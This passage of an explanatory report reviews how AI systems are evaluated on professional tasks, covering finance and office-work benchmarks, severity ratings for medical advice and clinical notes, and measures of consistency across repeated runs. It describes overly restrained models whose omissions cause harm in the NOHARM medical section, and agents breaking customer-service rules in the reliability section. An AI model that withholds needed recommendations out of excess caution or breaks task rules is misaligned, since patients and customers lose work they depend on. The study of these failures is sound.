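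A larger test of the same two models was less favourable to GPT-5.4. In *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 100 investment banking assignments that took human bankers five hours on average. GPT-5.4 was the best of nine models, but it failed nearly half of the rubric criteria. Bankers rated a selection of the AI deliverables from 1 (unusable) to 5 (ready to send to a senior colleague unchanged), and none received a 5. A 4 meant that the work needed only light edits. Lau and colleagues then found the rubric score that best matched a rating of 4 or 5, and only 16% of GPT-5.4's deliverables reached that score.

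This is compatible with FrontierFinance, where eight of GPT-5.4's ten workbooks did not need rebuilding, because a workbook can be worth repairing and still need hours of work. Even some deliverables that scored above 95% in the banking test were not ready for a client. But the bankers rated only AI work, and a demanding senior banker might also send back much of what junior bankers produce.

FrontierFinance's very simple harness may have lowered the AI scores. Each model had a desktop, a command line and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, and was told never to ask questions. When Yen and colleagues ran the same models in their own harness and in the AI companies' harnesses, the models did substantially better in the companies' harnesses. An unrelated investment research benchmark, also called *FrontierFinance* (2026), found that the harness affected results as much as the model did.

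The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because GPT-5.4 ran at extra-high reasoning effort and Opus 4.6 at high. Over all 25 tasks, GPT-5.4 averaged 89,000 reasoning tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 averaged 3,000. The six rebuilds may therefore be due as much to that set-up as to Opus 4.6 itself.

### Newer models

The published human-graded results for FrontierFinance still cover only GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have superseded. The benchmark's public release has no working automatic scorer, so comparable results for the newer models would require someone to grade their workbooks by hand.

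Other tests suggest that newer models would do better. In October 2026, Vals AI reported an overall score of 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which dates from the same period as Opus 4.6, and 76% for its successor, Sonnet 5.5. On discounted cash flow models, the score rose from 38% to 70%. The accuracy of the numbers improved less, from 58% to 65% on workbooks built from scratch.

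## Experts who rate how bad each failure is

FrontierFinance's graders judged severity only by whether a workbook needed rebuilding. In three larger studies, professionals sorted AI errors into several levels of harm. The studies cover office work in 44 occupations, advice to doctors about their patients, and doctors' consultation notes.

### What GDPval's graders compared

OpenAI built GDPval around the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector and recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience. Each expert supplied a request from their own line of work, any accompanying files, and a finished deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Each published task takes a professional nearly seven hours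 on average.

For each published task, every model produced three deliverables, and three experts from the occupation compared each one with the human's deliverable. Each model therefore had 1,980 comparisons, which took over an hour each on average. The files carried no maker's name, but graders could sometimes guess it because xAI's Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

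OpenAI's GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting. More than half of the PDFs it made contained stray black squares. When the researchers prompted it to check its work thoroughly, and in particular to look at images of its pages, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

### How bad GPT-5's losses were

To find out how many losses were more serious than that, Patwardhan and colleagues had a second group of experts sort each of GPT-5's losing deliverables into one of four categories.

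| Rating | Meaning | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation of fraud or an insult to a customer | About 3% |
| Bad | Unfit for use, but not dangerous or offensive | About 26% |
| Acceptable but subpar | Usable, though the human's work was stronger | About 48% |
| Model better | The second expert preferred the AI's work after all | About 23% |

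According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025), GPT-5 lost 61.2% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were bad or catastrophic, then bad and catastrophic losses made up about 18% of its deliverables. Someone who treated every loss as unusable work would therefore overestimate the share of unusable work more than threefold. Catastrophic losses made up about 1.8% of all deliverables, or one in 54. At that rate, a user who delegated 50 independent tasks would have about a 60% chance of at least one catastrophic failure.

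The conversion depends on how ties are counted. The table below applies the 3% to three counts of losses. For GPT-5.2, it uses GPT-5's figure, only as an illustration.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Won | 35.5% | 49.8% |
| Tied | 3.3% | 21.1% |
| Lost | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| 3% of losses | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 3% of losses and ties together | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 3% of losses when graders may not declare a tie | 1.9% | 1.2% |

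Ties hardly affect the estimate for GPT-5 because it had so few. GPT-5.2 tied about a fifth of the time, so its highest estimate is 1.7 times its lowest.

All these estimates assume that none of the wins were catastrophic, but nobody checked. A deliverable can beat a human's and still contain a serious error, especially if the human's contains one too or the grader misses it. One judge praised an unusually good piece of work by GPT-5.2 but added that "we still have some minor errors to correct". If 1% of GPT-5's wins and ties were catastrophic, its overall rate of catastrophic failures would be 2.2% instead of 1.8%.

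The 3% is also less precise than it looks. Its 95% interval would be 0.6% to 8.5% if it came from 3 deliverables out of 100, and 2.0% to 4.3% if it came from 30 out of 1,000.

The second experts reversed 23% of GPT-5's losses, which would add 14 percentage points to its win rate. But reviewing only losses can only help the model. If other experts had also reversed 23% of its wins, the net gain would have been about six points. GDPval's graders also disagree with each other about 23% of the time.

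The biggest gap in this follow-up is that nobody rated the human deliverables in the same way, so GPT-5's catastrophe rate could be higher or lower than that of the professionals it was compared with. If 3% of the human losses to GPT-5 were also catastrophic, the human rate would be about 1.1%, but the 3% is a guess. The comparison also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage because the human work was probably cleaner than professionals' usual first attempts. Every GDPval task went through at least three rounds of human review and revision before testing.

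GDPval's prompts also make the test easier than much real work, because they specify the job in detail and real clients often leave out context. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

GDPval's categories also fit harmful statements better than harmful omissions. The examples of catastrophe are all things a model might say or recommend, while missing detail appears only as an example of acceptable work. An expert who followed those examples closely could rate the share memo that omits the 30-day deadline "acceptable but subpar" because the accountant's memo was more complete.

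### Newer scores without severity ratings

Models have since improved a lot on GDPval. GPT-5.2 Thinking lost less than half as often as GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 Pro lost 25.9% of its comparisons and won 60% outright. Artificial Analysis (2026) was still running the tasks on new models in September and found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60.

No developer appears to have repeated the severity ratings. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2, it reported that 6.1% of ChatGPT's answers with web search contained errors, down from 8.8% for GPT-5.1, but it did not report how serious the errors were. The benchmark tables in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, omit GDPval.

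Without new severity ratings, readers can infer little about the worst errors from a better win rate. If 3% of GPT-5.2's losses were catastrophic, as with GPT-5, catastrophic failures would have halved to 0.9% of all its deliverables. But if most of the improvement came from tidier formatting and clearer writing, and GPT-5.2 made catastrophic errors as often as before, they would still affect 1.8% of its deliverables, or about 6% of its losses. Both cases are consistent with GPT-5.2 winning or tying 70.9% of the time.

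### Medical advice and the harm of leaving things out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) treats omissions as seriously as bad recommendations. It had doctors rate individual actions instead of whole deliverables. The benchmark, revised and enlarged in 2026, uses questions that doctors had sent electronically to specialists through Stanford's health system. Unlike exam-style cases, such questions have missing information and irrelevant details.

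The researchers narrowed 16,399 consultations to 100, ten from each of ten specialties. Specialists had to approve each case and its recommended answer, and in 61% of cases they made small changes or added missing details. The 2026 version also has 1,000 variants of these cases, in which some details differ but the right advice stays the same.

For each case, eight language models proposed good and bad recommendations. The researchers merged similar ones, which left 4,249 actions across the 100 cases, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three doctors rated every action on a nine-point scale, giving 12,747 ratings. Actions at the bottom of the scale would harm the patient, and actions at the top are so important that omitting them would cause harm. For a simple urinary tract infection, a standard antibiotic belongs near the top and an opioid for the pain near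 the bottom.

An AI system reads the case and recommends a plan. It can make errors of omission, which are failures to recommend something needed, and errors of commission, which are inappropriate recommendations. If a system recommends one of two equally good antibiotics, it isn't penalized for leaving out the other. The doctors' ratings determine whether each error is mild, moderate or severe.

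The list of actions, like Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios, can be incomplete. If none of the eight models proposed a vital test, no system can lose points for omitting it.

### Two ways to score a treatment plan

The 2025 version gave each case a safety score,

safety = 1 − min(25, a + 5b + 25c) / 25,

where a, b and c are the numbers of mild, moderate and severe errors. A plan with two mild errors and one moderate error scores 1 − 7/25, or 0.72. A single severe error brings the score to zero, however good the rest of the plan is, and so do five moderate ones. Further errors make no difference after that.

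This works like a gating condition for each case, but the average over all cases may still not show how often a plan fails. Wu and colleagues therefore also reported the share of cases with at least one severe error.

In the 2026 version, the main score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's recommendations that are appropriate, so errors of commission lower it. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommends, so omissions lower it. Both are weighted by severity, with mild, moderate and severe errors counting 1, 8 and 24. The combined score, called F1, is

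F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions. Omitting the first would do severe harm, omitting either of the next two would do moderate harm, and omitting any of the other four would do mild harm. A plan includes all but the first and recommends nothing inappropriate. Without weights, its recall is 6/7, or 86%, and its F1 is 92%. With the weights, its recall falls to 20/44, or 45%, and its F1 to about 63%. The weighted score makes the severe omission much more visible, though a plan with many smaller faults could also score 63%.

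### What NOHARM found

In the 2026 version, Wu and colleagues focused on 20 recent general-purpose models and four clinical tools that look up medical references before they answer. The advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. The clinical tools had the lowest rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

The researchers also found that if the doctor did nothing, this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. The worst AI system posed a severe risk about two-thirds as often as that, and the best less than a tenth as often. For a patient who can't see a specialist, comparing AI advice with doing nothing may be more relevant than comparing it with perfect advice.

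More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A doctor who only removes dangerous advice would fix none of these. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general-purpose models but made the clinical tools worse.

In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues measured "restraint", the tendency to avoid recommendations of uncertain value. The safest systems were moderately restrained. Prompting GPT-5, a relatively restrained model, to recommend more made its advice safer. The same kind of change made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less safe, because it already recommended freely. An evaluator who looked only for dangerous recommendations would tend to favour cautious systems and miss the harm their caution causes.

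General ability partly predicted safety. In the 2025 version, safety had correlations of 0.61 to 0.64 with scores on existing AI and medical knowledge benchmarks, so a straight-line prediction from a benchmark score accounts for about 40% of the differences in safety between models. Wu and colleagues concluded that such measures do not reliably predict safety. That is fair for a buyer choosing between two similar models, but a model that does well on other benchmarks will probably be safer too, though there will be many exceptions.

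NOHARM also applied its severity scale to people, which GDPval did not. In the 2025 version, ten internal medicine doctors worked on 30 of the cases, using any references they liked except AI tools. The best model scored higher on safety than the doctors. The average model gave more complete advice than they did and scored about the same on restraint. In the larger 2026 trial, many AI systems working alone scored higher than doctors who had AI help.

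These results favour the AI systems, but the scoring may exaggerate their lead. A busy doctor who writes a short plan can leave out steps they would routinely take, and each one counts as an omission. Language models don't face this time pressure, so they can write longer plans unless someone asks them to be brief. The comparison also included only ten doctors.

The severe harm rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice exactly, and no patient did. The researchers chose clinically significant cases from outpatient questions that had puzzled a primary care doctor, so the rates may not hold for routine visits or hospital patients. All the models did worse on the variants than on the original cases, although the right advice was the same, which suggests that rates from a single wording of each case are somewhat too low. The tests ended in June 2026, before the release of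 GPT-6 Astra and other current models.

### Errors in clinical notes

Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in a simpler task, turning a recorded consultation into a written note. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on this task in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They worked for Tortus AI, which has a product that writes such notes, and used their own platform, CREOLA.

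The team ran 18 experiments with different prompts and set-ups, each on 25 consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors looked for hallucinations (statements the transcript did not support) and clinically relevant omissions. They called an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

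The doctors found 191 hallucinations and 1,712 omissions in 450 notes. They rated 44% of the hallucinations as major, compared with 17% of the omissions. But omissions were so much more common that they accounted for 286 of the 370 major errors, or 77%. An evaluator who wanted to prevent the most harm would therefore start with omissions.

Changes to the prompt had large effects. Each row below covers 25 notes.

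| Set-up | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Same, with refined style instructions | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| GPT-4 extracts a list of facts first | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| GPT-4 fills in set fields | At most 4 | 61 | 130 |
| Same, after three rounds of refinement | 2 | 0 | 54 |

Extracting facts first made the notes much worse, although it was meant to make them more precise. The team could see this before any patient was affected because they had severity ratings for both set-ups.

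Asgari and colleagues report that their best prompts reduced major errors below the human rate. With the final set-up, GPT-4 made two major errors in 25 notes, or 0.08 per note. The human rate comes from an earlier study, which found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note but did not separate major errors from minor ones. The comparison therefore sets GPT-4's major errors against human errors of every kind. GPT-4 still does better in the fairer comparison, which counts all errors on both sides, with about 0.1 hallucinations and 2.2 omissions per note.

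Other evidence from the same project is less favourable to the AI. When clinicians on the team wrote notes from the transcripts, their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions. Since most major errors were omissions, the clinicians' notes may have been safer overall.

The best result is also uncertain because it rests on only 25 notes. None had a major omission, but the 95% interval for the share of notes with one still runs up to about 14%. And the team refined its prompts by testing them on the same consultations, so the final prompt probably suits those consultations better than it would suit new ones.

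### How much depends on the scale

Severity ratings are most convincing when the same people apply the same scale to two alternatives, as with CREOLA's prompts. A prompt that reduces major omissions from 61 to none is almost certainly better, even if other doctors would have counted 50 or 70 instead of 61.

Rates from different studies are much harder to compare. GDPval's examples of a catastrophic failure include insulting a customer. CREOLA grades possible harm on a five-level scale borrowed from the safety assessment of medical devices, and reserves "catastrophic" for death or very serious injury to several people. The death of one patient is "major", and a minor upset to one person is "minor". The same insult could therefore be "catastrophic" in GDPval and "minor" in CREOLA.

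Studies also differ in whose losses they count. NOHARM's raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so an unnecessary, expensive scan counted only to the extent that it might hurt the patient. A hospital manager or an uninsured patient might rate it differently. Most of the raters were specialists, and Wu and colleagues note that the ratings reflect how academic medical centres practise.

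Raters can appear to agree more than they do about how bad a failure is. In NOHARM, three doctors agreed on 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, but they counted as agreeing if their ratings were within two points of each other. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement that an action is appropriate, even though only ratings above 7 mean that omitting it would do moderate or worse harm. On a stricter test, which allowed at most one doctor to differ, and only by one point, they agreed on 84% of actions.

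The rule for combining ratings can affect the results as much as the ratings themselves. In the 2025 version of NOHARM, an error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it so. Suppose each doctor independently recognises a severe error as severe 80% of the time. All three will do so for 51% of severe errors, and at least two for 90%. A majority rule would produce a severe error rate nearly twice as high from the same ratings.

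The weights can change which system looks safer. Suppose one system makes a single severe error, and another makes a moderate error in each of four cases. Under the 2025 weights of 5 for a moderate error and 25 for a severe one, the first system loses 25 points and the second loses 20. Under the 2026 weights of 8 and 24, the first loses 24 and the second loses 32. Wu and colleagues tried a range of weights in 2025 and chose values that could shift somewhat without much changing which five models ranked safest, so their rankings probably don't depend on the exact numbers. But a stable ranking does not show that 25 mild errors are as bad as one severe error. Readers who disagree can apply their own weights only if they have the separate counts of mild, moderate and severe errors rather than just a combined score.

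## What happens when the same task is run many times

A severity rating describes one output. The same system may produce a better treatment plan or a dangerous one when given the same patient notes again, because language models generate text partly at random. Evaluators can estimate how much severity varies by running each task several times.

### Measures of repeated success

Two measures with confusingly similar names count successes over k attempts at a task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

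pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

Evaluators calculate pass@k and pass^k for each task and average the results. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 customer service test. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten versions of a function and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a business that sends every answer straight to a customer.

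In practice p is unknown, so evaluators count successes. If a model succeeds in four of five runs of a task, there are ten possible pairs of runs. All ten pairs contain at least one success, and in six of them both runs succeed, so pass@2 is 100% and pass^2 is 60%.

Rabanser and colleagues also use a measure called outcome consistency, which is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)².

It equals 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. The table compares two systems that would look the same on a benchmark with one run per task.

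| | Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass@5 | 99.97% | 80% |
| Pass^5 | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The system on the left is better for someone who can recognise a good result and is willing to try again, while the one on the right is better for someone who can learn which tasks not to give it.

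Outcome consistency should be reported with a success rate, because a system that fails every task every time also scores 1. The score also depends on the number of runs. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so a system that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0. An earlier version of the formula gave 0 to any task whose runs disagreed at all, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the public dashboard for Rabanser and colleagues' results. A task that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded three times.

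### How much real systems vary

Real systems fall between the two extremes, and some are now very consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 tasks in ordinary computer programs five times each. It completed 42 of them every time, two of them four times, and six never. Its average success rate was 87.2%. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, it would have completed only about half of the tasks all five times.

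Other tests found much less consistency. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 107 operations research tasks, such as planning problems that a company might solve mathematically, and ran each three times. The model solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. Of the 34 hard tasks, it solved 11 at least once and one every time.

| System | Runs per task | Succeeded at least once | Succeeded every time |
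|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, computer tasks | 5 | 88% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, operations research | 3 | 44% | 13% |

A model's consistency can also depend on the kind of task. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on one group of tasks and steadier on another, while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.

A stable average can hide a lot of this variation. *AgentLens* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 through the whole benchmark five times, and the overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points out of 100. But of the 32 scenarios that the test checked formally, 15 passed every time, one never passed, and 16 passed only sometimes. New failures in some scenarios are often offset by new successes in others, so the average barely moves. This offsetting doesn't help a user with a single job. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests work in business software,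 a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

This also means that a published single-run result depends partly on luck. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet on 87 tasks. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. About 22% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same task, and the rest came from differences between tasks. That estimate is itself uncertain, because scores varied between runs on 25% of the tasks the first time but on 46% in a repeat with the same settings on 50 of them. Either those 50 were unusually unstable or five runs are too few to measure instability well.

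Small differences between systems take many runs to detect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason and colleagues studied repeated runs on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They calculated that detecting a two-point improvement in the average success rate takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and detecting a one-point improvement takes about 36.

### Twenty scripts for a statistics contest

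Counting passes and failures does not show how bad the failures are. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, repeated a task on which they could measure the size of each error. The task came from a 2016 contest in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, including those not assigned at random. People who choose to take a drug may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups directly can mislead.

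Each contestant wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets they could not see. Every dataset contained the same 58 background variables from a real study. The organisers simulated who received the treatment and what happened to them, so they knew the true effect. For each dataset, the script had to estimate the average effect on the people treated and give a 95% interval around it. The contestants' code never became public, which makes it less likely that an AI system had learned the answers in training.

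Perrett and colleagues gave the contest instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI programming model that newer models have since replaced, and collected 20 independent scripts. They scored each script by its root mean squared error (RMSE), a measure of typical error size, expressed in standard deviations of the outcome. Statisticians usually call an effect of 0.8 standard deviations large.

| Result | Scripts | RMSE |
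|---|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 | None |
| Failed by a huge margin | 5 | 3.07; 1,160; 2,573; 112 billion; 219 billion |
| In between | 4 | Worse than the competitive scripts |
| Competitive | 8 | Similar to mid-ranking contest entries |

None of the scripts matched the best entries, which used the methods of ten years earlier. The eight competitive scripts' intervals were wider than most of the experts' but contained the true effect less often.

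Much of the variation came from the choice of method. All eight competitive scripts used causal forests, a machine learning method, through a ready-made software package. The quality of scripts that used this package was fairly predictable. The five disasters all used weighting, which counts some untreated people more heavily so that the untreated group resembles the treated one. The model wrote its own code for the weighting, often with the same mistakes.

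Because RMSE squares the errors, a few datasets can dominate it. The published figures for the worst script are consistent with enormous errors on just one or two of the 7,700 datasets, but also with large errors in both directions on many. The script with an RMSE of 3.07 had an average error of −2.8, and together these figures imply that it was wrong by more than 0.8 on at least two-thirds of the datasets. It has by far the lowest RMSE of the five, but it may have been useless more often than the others. Its errors would also be harder to spot than an effect of several billion standard deviations, which anyone would question.

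### How fair the comparison with experts was

Perrett and colleagues emphasise that the AI scripts varied much more than the experts' entries. The standard deviation of the RMSE was 0.029 for the experts and about 58 billion for the AI, but almost all of the AI figure comes from two scripts. Without them it falls to 709, almost all of which comes from the next two. A count of failures is more informative than the standard deviation. Eight of the 20 scripts (40%) were unusable, with a 95% interval of 19% to 64%.

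The spread among the experts also measures something slightly different from the spread among the scripts. The experts were different people who each submitted an entry they presumably expected to do well, and they had time to test it first. The researchers counted all 20 scripts from one model, including three that a single test run would have shown to be broken. A closer comparison would ask one statistician for 20 independent scripts, or let the model test several scripts on simulated data and submit the best. It is also unclear which entries the experts' figure covers. The contest had nine original entries, and the organisers later added nine more that combined features of the best methods. If the figure includes those, it probably understates how much independent experts differ.

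Still, the comparison is reasonable for a client, who usually receives either one statistician's chosen work or one run of an AI system. None of the nine original entries failed like the eight unusable scripts. If those eight failures had been distributed at random among the 29 pieces of work, the chance that all of them would be the AI's is only about 3%. But nine entries are too few to show that experts rarely fail, because the 95% interval for their failure rate extends up to 34%.

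Perrett and colleagues respond to the objection that a better prompt might have produced better scripts. They reply that writing one would take expertise in statistics and programming, so the result would reflect the person's skill, and that the human entrants needed no such help. The results partly support this reply. Telling the model to use an established package would probably have prevented the worst failures, but a user would have to know to ask for one. Telling the model to test its code, however, takes no expertise, and a prompt of that kind raised GPT-5's win rate on GDPval.

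Another objection is that the eight good scripts show the model can do the work. The researchers reply that consistency is part of expertise and necessary for any automated workflow. A third objection is that people would check the code before using it. The researchers reply with cases where checking did not prevent harm, including a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud service that they attribute to AI-written code, and a leading law firm's court filings that contained invented citations. They consider it an open question how reliably people can spot such errors.

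If a user ran all 17 working scripts on a dataset and took the median estimate, the five disastrous scripts could not determine the result, because the other 12 would outnumber them. But the median would not fix weaknesses the scripts share. For example, none of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a class of methods that consistently does well on this kind of problem.

### A finance study where people varied more

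A larger study, Huang, Menkveld and Yu's *AI “Errors”* (2026), found the opposite pattern. It compared AI analyses with an earlier project in which 164 research teams analysed 720 million trades in European stock index futures. Each team tested the same six hypotheses about how the market changed over time and reported an annual percentage change for each. Huang, Menkveld and Yu gave the same instructions to an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 sets of results. The table shows the range that contained the middle 80% of estimates, in percentage points per year.

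| Quantity | Human teams | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Realized spread, a measure of trading costs | 28.4 | 25.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | 3.7 | 0.1 |
| Realized spread for clients | 27.1 | 16.2 |
| Share of client trades made by market order | 2.5 | 120.2 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 248.5 | 11.5 |

The AI estimates varied less than the human teams' on five of the six measures. The exception was the share of client trades made by market order (an order to trade at once at the going price), which should have been one of the easiest to calculate because these orders are labeled in the data. A tenth of the AI runs put its growth at 120% a year or more, while nine-tenths of the human teams put it at 1% or less.

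The AI's advantage is smaller when extreme estimates are ignored. The middle half of the AI's estimates covered a narrower range than the human teams' on three quantities, a similar range on one and a wider range on two. Including outliers can make the gap much larger. For clients' realized spread, the standard deviation was about 490,000 for the human teams and 15 for the AI, mainly because one team reported a fall of more than six million percent a year. By the standard Perrett and colleagues applied to the contest scripts, the finance researchers would look very unreliable.

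Differences between the two studies help explain the contrast. Huang and colleagues' agent could revise any code that failed to run or left results missing, so no run counted as a failure for either reason. Their human results came from every team, while the statisticians in the other study were competing to produce the best method. The finance data also had no known right answer. Huang and colleagues call any difference between the AI's results and the human ones an "AI error" but take no position on which were correct.

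The AI runs agreed largely because they made the same choices. For the two hypotheses that the researchers examined in detail, all 158 runs estimated the trend with the same kind of statistical model, which only about 36% of the human teams used. No run removed outliers, though about a third of the teams did. Three other OpenAI models made similar choices, so rerunning the analysis on one of them would probably not have given an independent check.

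These shared habits sometimes helped. Many teams averaged daily percentage changes and scaled them up to a year, which biases the annual figure downwards and can produce absurdly large falls. The AI runs avoided this, and Menkveld calls that a "benevolent" type of AI error in *AI “Errors”*, his short summary of the paper.

But close agreement between runs can also be misleading. When Huang and colleagues recalculated every result with a standardised version of the choices behind it, half of the AI estimates of the annual change in market efficiency lay between +0.6% and +4.1%, while half of the human estimates lay between −29% and −0.9%. Someone who ran the AI ten times would probably be confident that the market had become more efficient, although most of the human teams' methods indicated that it had become less so. The difference remained when the researchers compared the AI with only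 the eight human teams that scored highest on research record, reproducible code and peer review.

### Reliability across 15 models

Perrett et al. and Huang et al. each tested essentially one model on one project, while Rabanser et al. looked for a trend across 15 models. Besides the customer service tasks, Rabanser et al. used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an AI agent to search the web, read files and reason in several steps. They ran every task five times and calculated 12 metrics in four groups.

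| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, types of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher on tasks the agent gets right, and a combined score |
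| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how severe the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. When possible, the researchers set the models to choose the most likely next word every time, so agents may vary more in ordinary use.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and very little on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Agents usually handled tool failures, but rewording an instruction could still reduce their accuracy.

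Newer models did follow the rules more often, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. The closer match doesn't necessarily help users decide which answers to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time matches its success rate perfectly if it reports 70% confidence on every answer. On GAIA, newer models were no better than older ones at giving higher confidence to their correct answers, and some were worse.

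The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how the two are scaled. On Princeton's dashboard, average accuracy over the two benchmarks ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Most robustness scores are already close to the maximum, so they can't rise much. Still, more accurate agents tend to be more reliable, with a correlation of about 0.92 between the two scores. The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, largely because it fails so regularly, compared with 0.55 for an agent that succeeds half the time. An agent that improves from 17% to 50% accuracy can therefore become less consistent even as it becomes much more useful.

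A single reliability figure also hides differences between kinds of work. On Princeton's *Agent* page, GPT-5.5 has 62.8% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.61 on one benchmark, and 79.5% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.84 on the other.

### The harm score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score described earlier from two other scores. Compliance is the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule. The harm score covers only the tasks on which the agent breaks a rule. Each of these tasks gets a weight based on its worst violation, from 0.25 for low severity to 1 for high, and the harm score is one minus the average weight.

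Suppose one agent commits a high-severity violation, such as cancelling a booking the customer wanted to keep, on 1% of tasks, and another commits a low-severity violation, such as a small clerical slip, on 4%.

| | 1% high severity | 4% low severity |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Harm score | 0 | 0.75 |
| Combined safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The combined score is the same because 4% × 0.25 equals 1% × 1, but few businesses would be indifferent between 40 clerical slips and ten wrongly cancelled bookings in every 1,000 tasks. On compliance alone, the agent that cancels bookings scores better. Only the harm score shows the difference in severity, because it averages only the tasks with violations. This also means it can be based on very few cases. Five runs of the 26 customer service tasks make 130 attempts, so an agent that breaks a rule 4% of the time produces only about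 five violations to average.

The severity levels are also more lenient than their names suggest. GPT-4o judges each error on a scale from 0 to 10. Its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity and give exposure of personal data as an example, but the calculation counts ratings up to 8 as medium. Exposing a customer's personal data could therefore receive half the weight of an irreversible deletion. Someone who considers a data leak as bad as a deletion would need to recalculate the scores.

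### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues accept that these metrics wouldn't matter for a perfect system, since it would also be perfectly consistent. They consider this irrelevant in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep making harder benchmarks. They also argue that reliability distinguishes systems with the same accuracy. If a system always fails on the same kinds of task, its developers can work on those and its users can avoid them, which isn't possible if it fails on different tasks each time.

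The objection gets stronger as accuracy rises, because a system with an average success rate of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%, so above 95% or so a separate consistency score adds little information. The best systems still score between about 10% and 80% on professional-task benchmarks, where consistency can vary widely. Even at GPT-6 Astra's 87.2% on computer tasks, consistency could have been between about 0.55 and 1, and it was 0.97. High accuracy puts no such limit on how severe the remaining failures are.

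Consistency is not always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time. They recommend that users weight each metric according to the needs of their own work, or leave it out.

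## Errors that recur or go unnoticed

Comparing repeated runs exposes errors that a system makes only some of the time, but not an error it makes every time, because the runs all agree. Other systems can catch such an error if they check the work and don't make the same mistake.

### Why a vote can't remove a shared error

Suppose three checkers each approve or reject a piece of work, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

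3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

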